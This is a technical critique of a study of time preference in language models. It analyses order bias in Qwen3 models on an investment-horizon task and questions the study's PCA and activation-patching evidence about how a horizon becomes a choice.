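| Horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42 / 29 | 34 / 31 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 months | 34 / 31 | 8 / 83 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
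| 6 months | 14 / 73 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 year | 55 / 23 | 47 / 6 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 2 years | 82 / 65 | 50 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 1 / 98 |
| 5 years | 92 / 83 | 53 / 6 | 0 / 100 | 3 / 94 |
| 10 years | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 20 years | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 95 / 90 |
| 50 years | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 82 / 73 |

On this task, a sharp switch from short-term to long-term choices reflects good reasoning, because an investment that pays in 10 years is useless for any earlier deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 makes this switch, going from 0 to 100 percent long-term choices between the 5-year and 10-year deadlines, and GPT-5.4 comes close. Qwen3-4B has the most gradual curve and the worst answers. Its share of long-term choices rises from 14 percent at 6 months to 92 percent at 5 years, when it should still be 0.

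Of the 30 models, only the larger commercial ones were coherent in 95 to 100 percent of their choices at 1 to 5 years. These were the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. Most open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer were below 50 percent.

### What order stability adds

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost always picks whichever option the prompt lists first, so its order stability is only 0 to 6 percent. Because each question appears in both orders, its 47 to 53 percent rate of long-term choices reflects the order of the options rather than uncertainty.

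Random sampling can't produce this either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues state their decoding settings for the questionnaire but not for the 30-model test, so the models may have sampled their answers. If a model chose the long-term option with the same probability p in both orders, its two answers would match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below one half. An order stability near zero requires a strong preference that reverses with the order. Values such as the 65 percent for Qwen3-4B at 2 years are harder to interpret, because some of the mismatches there could be chance.

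The two percentages in the table also determine how many questions the model answered the same way in both orders. Each horizon has 96 prompts, made up of 48 pairs whose two prompts differ only in order. At 1 year, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer in 11 pairs and different answers in 37. It made 53 long-term choices in total. The 37 mixed pairs contain one each, so the other 16 come from 8 pairs in which it chose long-term both times. The same arithmetic for the other horizons gives this breakdown.

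| Horizon | Qwen3-4B: short in both orders / depends on order / long in both | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507: short in both orders / depends on order / long in both |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35 / 13 / 0 | 48 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 year | 3 / 37 / 8 | 3 / 45 / 0 |
| 2 years | 0 / 17 / 31 | 0 / 48 / 0 |
| 5 years | 0 / 8 / 40 | 0 / 45 / 3 |
| 10 years | 0 / 0 / 48 | 0 / 0 / 48 |

The two models are more alike than their curves suggest. In both, as the horizon grows, questions go from a stable short-term answer, to one that depends on order, to a stable long-term answer. In Qwen3-4B, different questions go through the middle stage at different horizons, which makes the total look smooth. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, nearly all the questions are in the middle stage from 1 to 5 years. The horizon may still have a slight effect in that range, since the few stable pairs are short-term at 1 year and long-term at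 5, but three pairs out of 48 are too few to rely on.

The breakdown also limits how much the framing can matter at these horizons. At 2 years, all 48 pairs depend on order, so the long-term share is exactly half in every framing. At 1 and 5 years, even if all three stable pairs came from one framing, its share could move only as far as 25 or 75 percent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, however, write that different framings push Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 towards opposite choices at these horizons.

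Their summary describes the model as coherent and order-stable at horizons under 6 months, but their own figures contradict this. At 1 month, 33 of the 48 pairs depend on order, so they give no coherent answer. The model is fully stable only at 6 months and from 10 years on. The prompt repeats a phrase from one of the options ("6 months" or "10 years") only at 6 months and 10 years, not at 20 or 50 years, so matching the phrases could explain some of the stable answers. It could also explain why Qwen3-4B makes fewer long-term choices at 6 months than at 1 or 3 months, even though a shorter deadline is no reason to favour the 10-year investment.

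In the 8-month example that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answers correctly, the short-term option comes first, so a model that picks the first option would give the same answer. Deleting the deadline changes the answer, so the deadline does affect the choice, but the example doesn't show that the model compared 8 months with 10 years. Reversing the order of the options would be a simple check.

### Qwen3-4B and its later version

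Qwen3-4B can write out its reasoning before answering or skip it, and the results above come from the mode that skips it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version from July 2025, never writes out its reasoning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that this specialisation replaced a graded sensitivity to the horizon with something like a lookup pattern, because Qwen3-4B shows a graded curve in both modes.

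The comparison supports the claim that the two models differ, but it doesn't establish why. It covers one pair of models of one size, and anything else that changed between the two rounds of training could be responsible. Activation patching gives similar layer-by-layer results in both models, so the difference in their choices doesn't obviously correspond to a difference in where the computation takes place.

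It is also unclear which of the two models is better at the task. Qwen3-4B makes the coherent choice in 24 percent of cases at 1 to 5 years, and the later version does so in 50 percent. But choosing by position alone yields exactly 50 percent when the orders are balanced, so the higher score reflects no better use of the deadline. If only pairs with the right answer in both orders counted, each model would score 3 out of 144.

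### Whether Claude's step is a shortcut

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models are coherent "by heuristic, not reasoning". On their account, the models follow the rule "under 10 years, choose short-term" and don't check whether the investment pays in time.

The test can't separate these explanations because the later payment always comes at 10 years. A model that compares the deadline with the payment date will choose the short-term option when the deadline is under 10 years and the long-term option from 10 years on, which is also what the supposed rule requires. If the later payment came at 3 years and the deadline were 5 years, a model following the rule would still choose the short-term option, but a model that checked the date would find both options in time and could take the larger sum. The researchers scored the models against eight possible decision rules, but they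 note that at these payment dates, choosing the option closest to the deadline gives the same answers as choosing the one that can deliver by the deadline.

Their main argument is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two smaller models, become order-biased at 20 and 50 years. This is a weakness in the models, since the later option is worth far more at those horizons. But it is weak evidence about how they handle the deadline, because at 20 years the deadline no longer excludes either option. The same two models are also strongly order-biased when the prompt states no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chooses the long-term option in 94 percent of prompts that list the short-term option first and in 17 percent of those that list it second. A model that correctly discarded options that came after the deadline, and chose by position whenever more than one was left, would show the same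 pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 has almost no order bias in either situation.

Gradation may be easier to find in how these models respond to money. Without a deadline, GPT-5.4 chose the long-term option in 62.5 percent of prompts when that option paid 100,000 dollars and in every prompt when it paid 300,000. Over the nine and a half years between the short-term and long-term payments, these sums are returns of about 18 and 33 percent a year, so the return at which GPT-5.4 switches to the long-term option is around the lower figure and depends on the wording. The same increase moved Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 only from 94 to 100 percent. Since it was already near 100 percent, it could be just as sensitive to money but switch at sums the test didn't include.

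### Other tests of time preference

Studies with other formats also find choices at the extremes. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) compared two earlier OpenAI models with people and found both models less patient. GPT-3.5 had a lexicographic preference for earlier rewards, meaning that it ranked options by date and used the amount only to break ties, so no finite sum could make it wait. Newer models, by contrast, had a low k on the Kirby questionnaire, which indicates patience. This difference is a reason not to generalize about how patient language models are.

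*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) asked 12 models directly for a switching point. The prompt listed eight choices between an earlier sum and 20 cents in four weeks, and the model replied only with the number of the first choice where it would wait. The researchers used this number to calculate a discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps over the delay. They then told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how far the average discount factor moved, with a maximum of 0.33.

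Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came near that maximum. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same number in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's and GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied from trial to trial. An average discount factor doesn't show this difference, because a model that always answers "4" and one that answers at random can have similar averages.

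The format also hides some failures. A model that answered the eight questions one at a time might choose to wait at the third and refuse to at the fifth, but a model that gives a single number can't contradict itself this way. The list can't reveal order bias either, because the earlier sum is always option A. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the steering study of Qwen3-32B, avoids the first problem by asking about each amount separately before estimating the switching ratio.

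*EconEvals* (2025) tests preference and competence separately. To test preference, it has models choose for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after 1 month, 6 months, 1 year or 5 years. If a model's choices are consistent enough, they imply a yearly interest rate. To test competence, the prompt states an interest rate from 1 to 20 percent, and the later sums are close to the point where the right answer changes. The investment test lacks this variation, which matters because a model that uses a fixed cut-off can't be right at every rate.

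Choices that unfold over time seem harder to explain by a stable preference. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put models in a job search where wage offers arrive one at a time and the model either accepts an offer or waits for the next. A patient searcher holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest offer a model accepts indicates how much it discounts the future. This inference requires a single cut-off, because no discount rate explains accepting one wage and rejecting a higher one in the same situation. In the 2025 version of the study, they infer discount rates from these decisions but report that the responses are not always consistent with any stable preference.

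### Acting on time that passes

All of these tests state the relevant time in the prompt, and it stays the same while the model answers, whereas a deadline in a live conversation gets closer with every message. The model has no clock, so it can account for elapsed time only if the text contains timestamps or other clues.

In 2025, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues gave the name "temporal blindness" to a failure of this kind in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. By default, these agents treat the situation as unchanged since the last message, so an agent that looked up a price an hour ago may reuse it when it should look again. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also cite tests from 2025 and 2026, including one by Sehgal and colleagues on strategic dialogues, in which models fail to keep track of a real-time deadline even when they reason correctly about one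 counted in turns.

These failures need not involve collapse. A model that answers the investment question wrongly has "5 years" in its prompt, while an agent without timestamps may never receive the elapsed time. To test whether an agent uses elapsed time, researchers would have to put timestamps in the text, change only the gap between them, and check whether the decision changes at the right gap.

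## From horizon to choice across the last tokens of the prompt

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to follow, layer by layer and token by token, how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 turns a time horizon in its prompt into a choice before it writes a letter. They conclude that attention converts the horizon into a choice at the turn boundary. In this model's template, the boundary has four tokens: a marker that ends the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens the next message, and the word "assistant". After one more line break, the model writes "I choose:" and a letter.

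### Reducing 2,560 numbers to two or three

The researchers ran the model on 4,588 investment prompts, each with either no horizon or one of 16 horizons from one second to five centuries. The amounts and delays also varied. At 15 of the 36 layers and 16 places in the prompt and reply, they recorded activations in the residual stream and, separately, what attention and the MLP add to it.

Each activation has 2,560 numbers, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the activations differ most. Let hᵢ be the activation for prompt i at one token and layer, and h̄ the average over all n prompts. The covariance table is

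C = (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ,

and the variance along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

PCA doesn't use labels, unlike a linear probe. Researchers plot the activations along the top components and then colour the points by horizon or choice. At layer 24 of the end-of-message marker, the first three components explain 43.8, 29.8 and 7.8 percent of the variance in the residual stream. At layer 31 of "assistant", they explain 70.7, 16.3 and 7.3 percent.

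### The account of the turn boundary

The plots change across the four tokens as follows.

| Token | Horizons | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-message marker | In order from seconds to centuries | Long-term and short-term overlap heavily |
| Line break | Begin to split into two branches | A noisy separation appears |
| Start-of-message marker | Two branches | The separation grows |
| "assistant" | In order within each branch | Long-term and short-term separate cleanly |

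Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the change to attention because its output changes in the same order. At the end-of-message marker, the attention output varies with the horizon but not with the choice, and by "assistant" it separates the two choices. They place the change in layers 18 to 24.

They also point to the line break, where the attention output follows a V-shaped path through the middle layers while the residual stream changes smoothly. They interpret the V as attention reorganising the representation. But this contrast would be unsurprising whatever attention was doing, because the residual stream is a running sum and tends to change gradually, while each layer's attention output is a new addition that needn't resemble the previous one. The researchers also recorded nothing from layers 13 to 17, where they say the V begins.

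### Which components change the choice

Plots can't show that the model uses what they display, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran activation patching on 71 pairs of these prompts. Call the two prompts in a pair A and B, and their logit differences y(A) and y(B). Copying a component's output from run A into run B gives the score

recovery = (y(patched) − y(B)) / (y(A) − y(B)).

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it moved B's logit difference all the way to A's. Copying from B into A measures disruption, which is the share of the difference that the patch removes from A.

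Attention at layer 24 had the largest effect, with a disruption of about 0.56. If A and B had logit differences of +4 and −4, this would take A from +4 to about −0.5, just enough to change the answer. Attention at layer 21 scored about 0.31, and the MLPs at layers 35 and 31 scored about 0.27 and 0.24. For the most important attention layers, disruption was much higher than recovery, which means that corrupting one of them damages the choice but restoring it alone doesn't bring the choice back.

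Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as a sparse circuit. But when they used gradients to estimate effects on shorter prompts without stated horizons, the effect was spread so widely that no single attention head or neuron reached 1 percent of the total. These results are compatible because patching replaced the output of a whole layer, which adds up many small contributions. The circuit is therefore sparse across layers, but not across the heads and neurons within them.

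The methods also agree more closely on some results than on others. Four methods place temporal preference in layers 17 to 35, but that range covers 19 of the model's 36 layers. Attention at layer 24 is a more specific point of agreement, since it stands out in all four methods other than probing.

However, layer 24 matters for more than preferences. In a separate experiment, the model classified goals such as "cook a warm dinner for the family" and "become a top chef in the city" as short-term or long-term. Attention at layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention layer except layer 0, which the researchers excluded because it mostly reflects the different words in the goals. This task offers no options with rewards and delays, so the layer may help the model produce answers in general. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap could come from a shared decision readout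 rather than a shared representation of time.

### Prompts with and without a deadline

In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts state a horizon. In 10 pairs neither does, and in the other 4 only one does. (In one passage, Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that all the patching compared a prompt that had a horizon with one that didn't, which contradicts this count.)

They compared the pairs by measuring how uncertain patching made the model about its next token. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the entropy is

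H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. Patching MLP outputs raised the entropy to about 1.4 when both prompts had a horizon but only to about 0.30 when neither did. These values correspond to about 4 and 1.35 equally likely tokens. Patching attention showed a different pattern: without horizons, the effect was a sharp spike at layers 21 and 22, and with horizons it was broader. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the MLPs process the deadline, while the model's default preference relies mainly on attention.

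This conclusion rests on only ten pairs, and the way the researchers selected them may also have affected it. They required the two prompts in a pair to have different logit differences, but not to lead to different choices. In the 30-model test, this model chose the long-term option in 96 percent of prompts without a deadline. If both prompts in a pair lead to the same choice, the probability of that choice can stay high throughout patching, whichever component determines the choice.

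The entropy of 1.4 is also too high to come only from uncertainty between two letters, which gives at most ln 2, or 0.69. The model must have given substantial probability to other tokens too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues saw the same peak when they patched the residual stream in the 8-month example, and they describe it as genuine uncertainty on the way from one answer to the other. The patch may instead have created a mixture of activations that the model doesn't encounter on ordinary prompts.

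### Nine Qwen3 models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching in nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, patching the residual stream recovered half of the difference at about 65 to 70 percent of the model's depth and nearly all of it by 80 percent. In a 36-layer model, 65 to 70 percent of the depth is around layers 23 to 25.

The attention effect also peaked at 60 to 70 percent of the depth in every model, but the peak was lower in larger models. Peak recovery was 0.86 to 0.92 in the smallest models (0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters) and 0.18 to 0.30 in those with 4 to 14 billion. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the computation is more distributed in larger models.

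The recovery formula could also explain why the peaks are lower in larger models. It divides by y(A) − y(B), which is close to zero when a model barely distinguishes the two prompts. If the logit differences are only 0.1 apart, a patch that moves the output by 0.09 scores 0.9. Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn about this for the smallest models, which have the high peaks. The location of the peak is therefore better established than the decline in its height with model size.

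### Where in the prompt the patches act

The experiments on the 71 pairs don't test whether the conversion from horizon to choice happens at the turn boundary. The researchers replaced the residual stream only at the last token before the letter that follows "I choose:". They replaced attention and MLP outputs at all tokens at once. Either kind of patch could produce the same result whether the conversion happened at the boundary, earlier in the prompt or just before the letter.

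Two other experiments come closer. In the 8-month example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched one position at a time from position 50 to 160, comparing the prompt with a copy that lacked the 8-month line. The effects came from positions 83 to 106, which hold the 8-month line, and from positions 130 to 140. They identify the second region with the words "I choose:" and the letter in the model's reply, and conclude that attention retrieves the horizon there.

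But these positions probably lie earlier, in the user's message. The published wording for this kind of prompt has about 50 tokens of instructions between the 8-month line and the end of the message. That would put positions 130 to 140 in the instruction that shows the answer format, which also contains "I choose:" and both letters. If this count is right, the horizon has already influenced activations at the format instruction, before the turn boundary, and the sweep ended before it reached the reply.

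The experiment with goals tested every token, including the boundary. The prompts had 34 tokens, and the last was the line break after "assistant", where the model had to predict "short" or "long". Patching the residual stream one token at a time had its main effects in three places:

- the words of the goal, in layers 0 to 19
- the words "short-term or long-term" in the question, in layers 12 to 26
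- the last line break, in layers 20 to 35.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report no comparable effect at the four tokens from the end-of-message marker to "assistant". On this task, the information used at the last token seems to come mostly from the question. However, patching single tokens can miss information that several tokens share, and classifying a goal is a different task from choosing an investment.

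For the investment prompts, a direct test would be to block attention from all later tokens to the four boundary tokens. The activations at those tokens can affect the letter only through this attention. If the choices stayed the same, the separation at "assistant" would be a by-product rather than a step in the decision. If they changed, the researchers could restore attention to the four tokens one at a time to find which ones matter.

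### Separation that appears too early

Rios-Sialer and colleagues don't discuss a further problem with the plots. Each layer's computation at a token can use only what lower layers have computed for earlier tokens, so layer 18's output at the first line break can't affect "assistant" before layer 19. If layers 18 to 24 gradually convert the horizon into a choice across the boundary, the choices shouldn't separate in the lower layers of "assistant".

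At "assistant", however, the two choices separate from the early layers onward, and at the line break after it they separate from layer 0. Attention at layer 0 can only mix the tokens' input vectors, which contain the words of the prompt and nothing the model has worked out from them, so the early separation must come from something close to the wording that happens to correlate with the eventual choice.

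The reward amounts are one candidate. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' published configuration, both rewards come from the same range, $1,000 to $100,000, so the "long-term" option sometimes pays no more than the "short-term" one. A model that compares the amounts would then choose differently depending on which is larger. A mixture of input vectors weighted towards one option could reflect that option's amount long before the model compares the two.

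This explanation doesn't account for why the choices overlap at layer 0 of the end-of-message marker, which can attend to the same words. Different tokens can attend to different words, so "assistant" may pick up a cue that the marker doesn't. Or the cue may be present at the marker, but along a direction that the plots don't show.

The patching results suggest that the choice forms in the middle layers and depends little on the early separation. In the experiment with goals, patching layers 0 to 19 at the last line break had no detectable effect on the logit difference. Between layers 20 and 27, the effect rose to about 80 percent of the full difference. In the 8-month example, recovery at the last token before the letter was about 0.1 at layer 20 and reached about 1.0 at layer 24. Another passage about the same example gives about 0.5 at layer 19, so exactly where recovery begins to rise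 is uncertain.

One could test this by training a classifier to predict the choice from the horizon and the amounts, delays and order of the options, without activations. If it did as well as a classifier trained on layer 0 activations, those variables would be enough to explain the early separation.

### Flips of direction that PCA cannot establish

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't settle on a stable direction for encoding the horizon until the turn boundary. Before then, short horizons lie on the negative side of the first component at the end of the section with the instruction to select an option, but on the positive side at the end of the format instructions.

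This could be an artefact of the method. The data has the same variance along a principal component v as along −v, because (−v)ᵀC(−v) = vᵀCv, so PCA may return either one. For these plots, the researchers fitted PCA separately for every combination of layer, position and component type, so the sign could differ from one fit to the next.

They then aligned the signs of neighbouring fits by checking whether the projections correlated. This makes neighbouring layers consistent within the plot for one token, but it doesn't link the plots for different tokens, where Rios-Sialer and colleagues find the flips. Aligning neighbouring positions wouldn't help either, because it would also remove any real reversal between them. The plots therefore can't show whether the direction really flips.

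A component can also represent different variables in different fits. If horizon has the largest variance at one token and amount has the largest at the next, the first component switches from horizon to amount even though the horizon's direction stays the same. To measure stability, researchers could fit a regression for the logarithm of the horizon at one token and apply the same weights at the others. If those weights predicted poorly or in reverse, the direction itself would have changed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare directions by cosine similarity, but only across layers and component types at the boundary. There the directions are similar in nearby layers but differ between layers 0 to 12 and layers 18 and above.

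The three-dimensional plots avoid the sign problem because they use a single PCA for all layers and positions. The horizons split into two branches in these plots, so the objection to the flips doesn't apply to the branches.

### What an overlap can hide

The account also relies on the claim that the end-of-message marker doesn't yet encode the choice, based on the two choices overlapping in plots of the first three principal components. But PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction can separate two groups perfectly while holding little variance. At layer 24 of that marker, the third component holds 7.8 percent of the variance, so a direction that separated the choices perfectly but held only 5 percent would not appear among the first three.

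In the researchers' own probing data, the top two PCA components showed no visible separation between short-term and long-term for answers without time words, yet the linear probe classified them almost perfectly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues present this as evidence that PCA can miss a real direction. PCA may also have missed one at the end-of-message marker, where they report no probe for the choice on the investment prompts.

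At the end-of-message marker, the activations for prompts without a horizon lie away from the curve formed by the sixteen horizons, but by "assistant" they lie on it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as the model's default preference lining up with the time scale. The model may also still represent that the deadline is missing, but along a direction that is no longer among the top two components once the choices account for more of the variance.

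Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their plots descriptive and didn't test statistically whether the groups separate. A probe trained to predict the choice at each of the four tokens would show when the information becomes available, but not when the model commits to an answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) offers a stricter criterion for yes-or-no answers. At each point in the reply, it takes the difference between the scores the model would give to "yes" and "no" if it had to answer there. The model counts as committed from the earliest point where this difference favours the final answer by a set margin and keeps favouring it until the answer appears. The same measure, applied to the letters a) and b), could show whether the model has committed to an option before it writes "I choose:".

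### Choices, horizons and the order of the options

The colours in the plots show the model's choices, which depend partly on the horizon, so an axis that encodes only the horizon can appear to separate the choices. Suppose half the choices are long-term and the correlation between choice and log horizon is r. On an axis that encodes only the log horizon, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the averages of the two groups are 2r apart and the standard deviation within each group is √(1 − r²).

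With r = 0.8, the averages are 1.6 apart and the spread within each group is 0.6. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, a cut halfway between the averages sorts 91 percent of the prompts correctly, even though the axis contains no information about the choice except what the horizon provides. With r = 0.4, the same cut sorts only 67 percent correctly because the groups overlap heavily.

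The choices overlap at the end-of-message marker even though the horizons are already in order there, which suggests that horizon and choice are only modestly correlated in these prompts. A strong correlation would have separated the choices too. This supports Rios-Sialer and colleagues, because the clean separation at "assistant" must then involve something besides the horizon. That could be the decision, but it could also be the amounts, the delays or the order of the options.

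The order of the options is a particular concern because this model mostly picks the first one at deadlines of 1 to 5 years. The list of variables for the 4,588 prompts doesn't mention order. If the short-term option always came first, with the label a), then whenever the model chose it, the model also chose the first option and the letter "a". In that case, one couldn't tell from the plots whether the model preferred the near future or was preparing to print "a". If the order did vary, it would determine many of the choices at medium horizons, and the separation might partly reflect which option came first.

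The labels "short-term" and "long-term" are also imperfect because their ranges overlap. Short-term delays range from 1 day to 20 years, and long-term delays from 1 to 100 years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that in a small fraction of pairs, the "short-term" option doesn't pay out first. If each range has five delays evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and every combination occurs equally often, that fraction is 4 of 25, or 16 percent.

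Comparing prompts that have the same horizon, amounts and delays but list the options in reverse order would remove most of these problems. A representation of temporal preference should then depend on which option the model chooses, and a representation of the answer should depend on that option's letter.

### The horizon after the choices separate

In the plots by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the choices have separated at "assistant", but the horizons are still in order within each branch. The order is also visible at the line break after "assistant", at the word "choose" in the reply and at the letter itself. This is less drastic than their statement that attention "collapses" the continuous horizon into a binary preference.

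This is evidence against the idea that the model destroys the horizon in order to choose. The objections about signs don't affect it, because reversing an axis leaves the order intact. The horizon may have survived the conversion, or attention may have copied it again from the prompt, but either way the graded information is present when the model outputs its answer.

The second component's falling share of the variance wouldn't show that the model was gradually losing the horizon, even if that component carried the horizon. At "assistant", its share falls from 28.7 percent at layer 24 to 16.3 percent at layer 31, while the first component's share rises from 49.0 to 70.7 percent. But these are shares of a total that can grow from layer to layer. If the total variance grows by more than 76 percent between the two layers, the second component has more variance at layer 31 than at layer 24.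 For that to happen, the activations would need to spread out by only about a third.

It is less certain how finely the model still distinguishes horizons at this point. The order from seconds to centuries could come largely from the unit words, as with the probes for duration. The sixteen horizons also include 6 months and 1 year but nothing between them, so the plots can't show whether the model still distinguishes 8 months from 6 when it chooses. To test this, researchers could run the log-horizon regression with held-out units at the last token before the letter, using only prompts that led to the same choice, and then intervene along the resulting direction.

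## Competing explanations of the binary choice

When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 writes the letter of its choice, its activations still seem to represent the time horizons in order. Yet at deadlines of one to five years, the letter depends almost entirely on which option comes first. Several explanations fit both observations, partly because Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the model's choices for each horizon but not the logits behind them. The explanations predict different logits, and more than one could be true.

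### Five explanations and what each predicts

The binary choice may come from the answer format. Greedy decoding turns a score that rises smoothly with the horizon into a) or b), which produces a single abrupt switch. If this is the whole explanation, the logit difference should shrink steadily as the horizon approaches the switch and grow again after it. The model should also give graded answers to questions that allow them, such as how to split a sum between the two investments. But the format alone can't explain why the model follows the order of the options, because it would give the same choice in both orders.

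**A correct threshold rule.** If a model checks the date of the later payment, its logit difference should stay flat up to 10 years and jump there, and the jump should move if that date changes. Claude Opus 4.7's choices fit this prediction, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's don't.

Being listed first may add more to an option's score than the horizon does. If so, changing the horizon should move the logits in both option orders without changing the letter the model chooses.

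Post-training could sharpen a model's choices, exaggerating small differences between options. In this stage, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to follow instructions and give definite answers. Sharpening in the strict sense multiplies every logit difference by the same constant greater than 1, which makes sampled answers more consistent but never changes which letter scores higher.

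Sharpening alone can't explain the difference between Qwen3-4B and its later version. At a 5-year deadline, Qwen3-4B chose the long-term option in both orders for 40 of 48 questions, and the later version did so for 3. If the later version were only a sharpened copy, Qwen3-4B must already have favoured the option listed first on nearly all of these questions, so its chance of choosing long-term in both orders would have been below one half for each of them. That makes 40 out of 48 practically impossible. Training must have given the two versions different weights for the horizon and the order, or different horizons at which they are equally likely to choose either option.

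**The readout may ignore the graded direction.** The later layers may depend only on something coarser than the time horizon, such as whether the prompt repeats the phrase "6 months" or "10 years". A probe would still recover the difference between one year and five, but that difference wouldn't affect the logits. An angle near 90 degrees between the readout and the mediator would fit this explanation but not prove it, because the model may read a second copy of the horizon.

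### A graded score behind three kinds of answer

A simple model shows how the answer format and an order cue could together produce the observed choices. It is an illustration and not a fit to measured logits. Let d be the logit of the long-term option minus that of the short-term option, and let

d = β · ln(H / 2.24 years) + b · o, with b = 1.15β.

H is the horizon, β is a positive number that sets how strongly the horizon counts, and o is +1 if the long-term option comes first and −1 if it comes second. The 2.24 years is the geometric mean of the two delays, √(0.5 · 10), which is the midpoint between 6 months and 10 years on a logarithmic scale. Without the order term, the formula picks the option whose payment date is closer to the horizon on that scale. This rule is wrong for the task because an investment that pays after the deadline is useless, however close to the deadline it pays.

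The table gives d in units of β. The last column is the number of questions, out of 48 at each horizon, on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 behaved as the formula predicts.

| Horizon | d, long-term first | d, short-term first | Predicted answer | Questions that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −2.14 | −4.44 | short-term | 15 |
| 3 months | −1.04 | −3.34 | short-term | 40 |
| 6 months | −0.35 | −2.65 | short-term | 48 |
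| 1 year | +0.34 | −1.96 | whichever is first | 45 |
| 2 years | +1.04 | −1.26 | whichever is first | 48 |
| 5 years | +1.95 | −0.35 | whichever is first | 45 |
| 10 years | +2.65 | +0.35 | long-term | 48 |
| 20 years | +3.34 | +1.04 | long-term | 48 |
| 50 years | +4.26 | +1.96 | long-term | 48 |

For horizons of 6 months or more, the formula predicts 330 of 336 answers. In the illustration, a score that keeps changing with the horizon produces the three kinds of answer that Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute to a lookup pattern. Between horizons of one and five years, d rises by 1.61β in either order without crossing zero.

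The choices alone can't show that the model works this way. Any b between about 0.81β and 1.5β gives the same predictions. So does replacing the logarithm with any other rising function that is below −b at 6 months, between −b and b from one to five years, and above b from 10 years on. A step function with three levels meets these conditions, so a model that had only the categories "about 6 months", "in between" and "about 10 years" would print the same letters as one with a precise representation of the deadline.

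The formula also bears on how the model picked its answers, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues don't specify for this test. Under greedy decoding, β can have any positive value. If the model sampled in proportion to its probabilities, β would have to be about 10. The margin is smallest, at 0.35β, for the 48 prompts at 6 months with the long-term option first and the 48 at 10 years with the short-term option first, and the model never chose the wrong side in these. With β at 10, the chance of that is about 6 percent, and it falls quickly for smaller values. But a β of 10 would also make the logit differences reach 26 within the range from 6 months to 10 years, about twice the average of 10 to 14 that the same model shows when it classifies goals as short-term or long-term. Greedy decoding, or something close to it, is therefore the more plausible assumption.

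### Why the illustration fails at short deadlines

The formula fails for deadlines under 6 months. It predicts increasingly firm short-term answers as the deadline gets closer, but the share of long-term choices rises again, to 8 percent at 3 months and 34 percent at 1 month. All of these long-term choices come from questions on which the model's answer changed when the order of the options changed. A very short deadline therefore weakens the effect of the horizon relative to the order cue, rather than making the model prefer the long-term option.

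Neither option pays in time at 1 month or at 3 months. A model that checked both dates would have no basis for choosing between the options and could fall back on the order in which they were listed. That could explain why the model might follow the order at 1 month, but at 3 months it gave a stable short-term answer to 40 of the 48 questions.

A matching rule does better. It scores each option by how similar its delay D is to the horizon H, taking the smaller of H/D and D/H. An option that pays exactly at the horizon scores 1, and one that pays at half or twice the horizon scores 0.5. The short-term option then leads by 0.16 at 1 month, 0.48 at 3 months, 0.95 at 6 months and 0.40 at 1 year. With an order cue worth 0.45, the rule gives order-driven answers at 1 month, short-term answers at 3 and 6 months, order-driven answers again from 1 to 5 years, and long-term answers at 10 and 20 years.

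That agrees with what the model mostly does at eight of the nine horizons, though only if the order cue is between 0.40 and 0.475. The rule fails at 50 years. The long-term option leads by only 0.19 there, so the order should decide, but the model always chose long-term. Adding a constant lean towards the long term, like the one the model shows when there is no deadline, doesn't fix this. The long-term option leads by more at 5 years (0.40) than at 50, so any constant that made the answers stable at 50 years would also make them stable at 5 years, and they aren't.

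Both formulas give the horizon a graded effect, but neither correctly describes how the model uses it. In both, the midpoint between the options also depends on the delays, so moving the later payment from 10 years to 40 should double the midpoint to 4.47 years. If the midpoint did not move, the model would be reacting only to the length of the horizon.

### Averaging the logits over both orders

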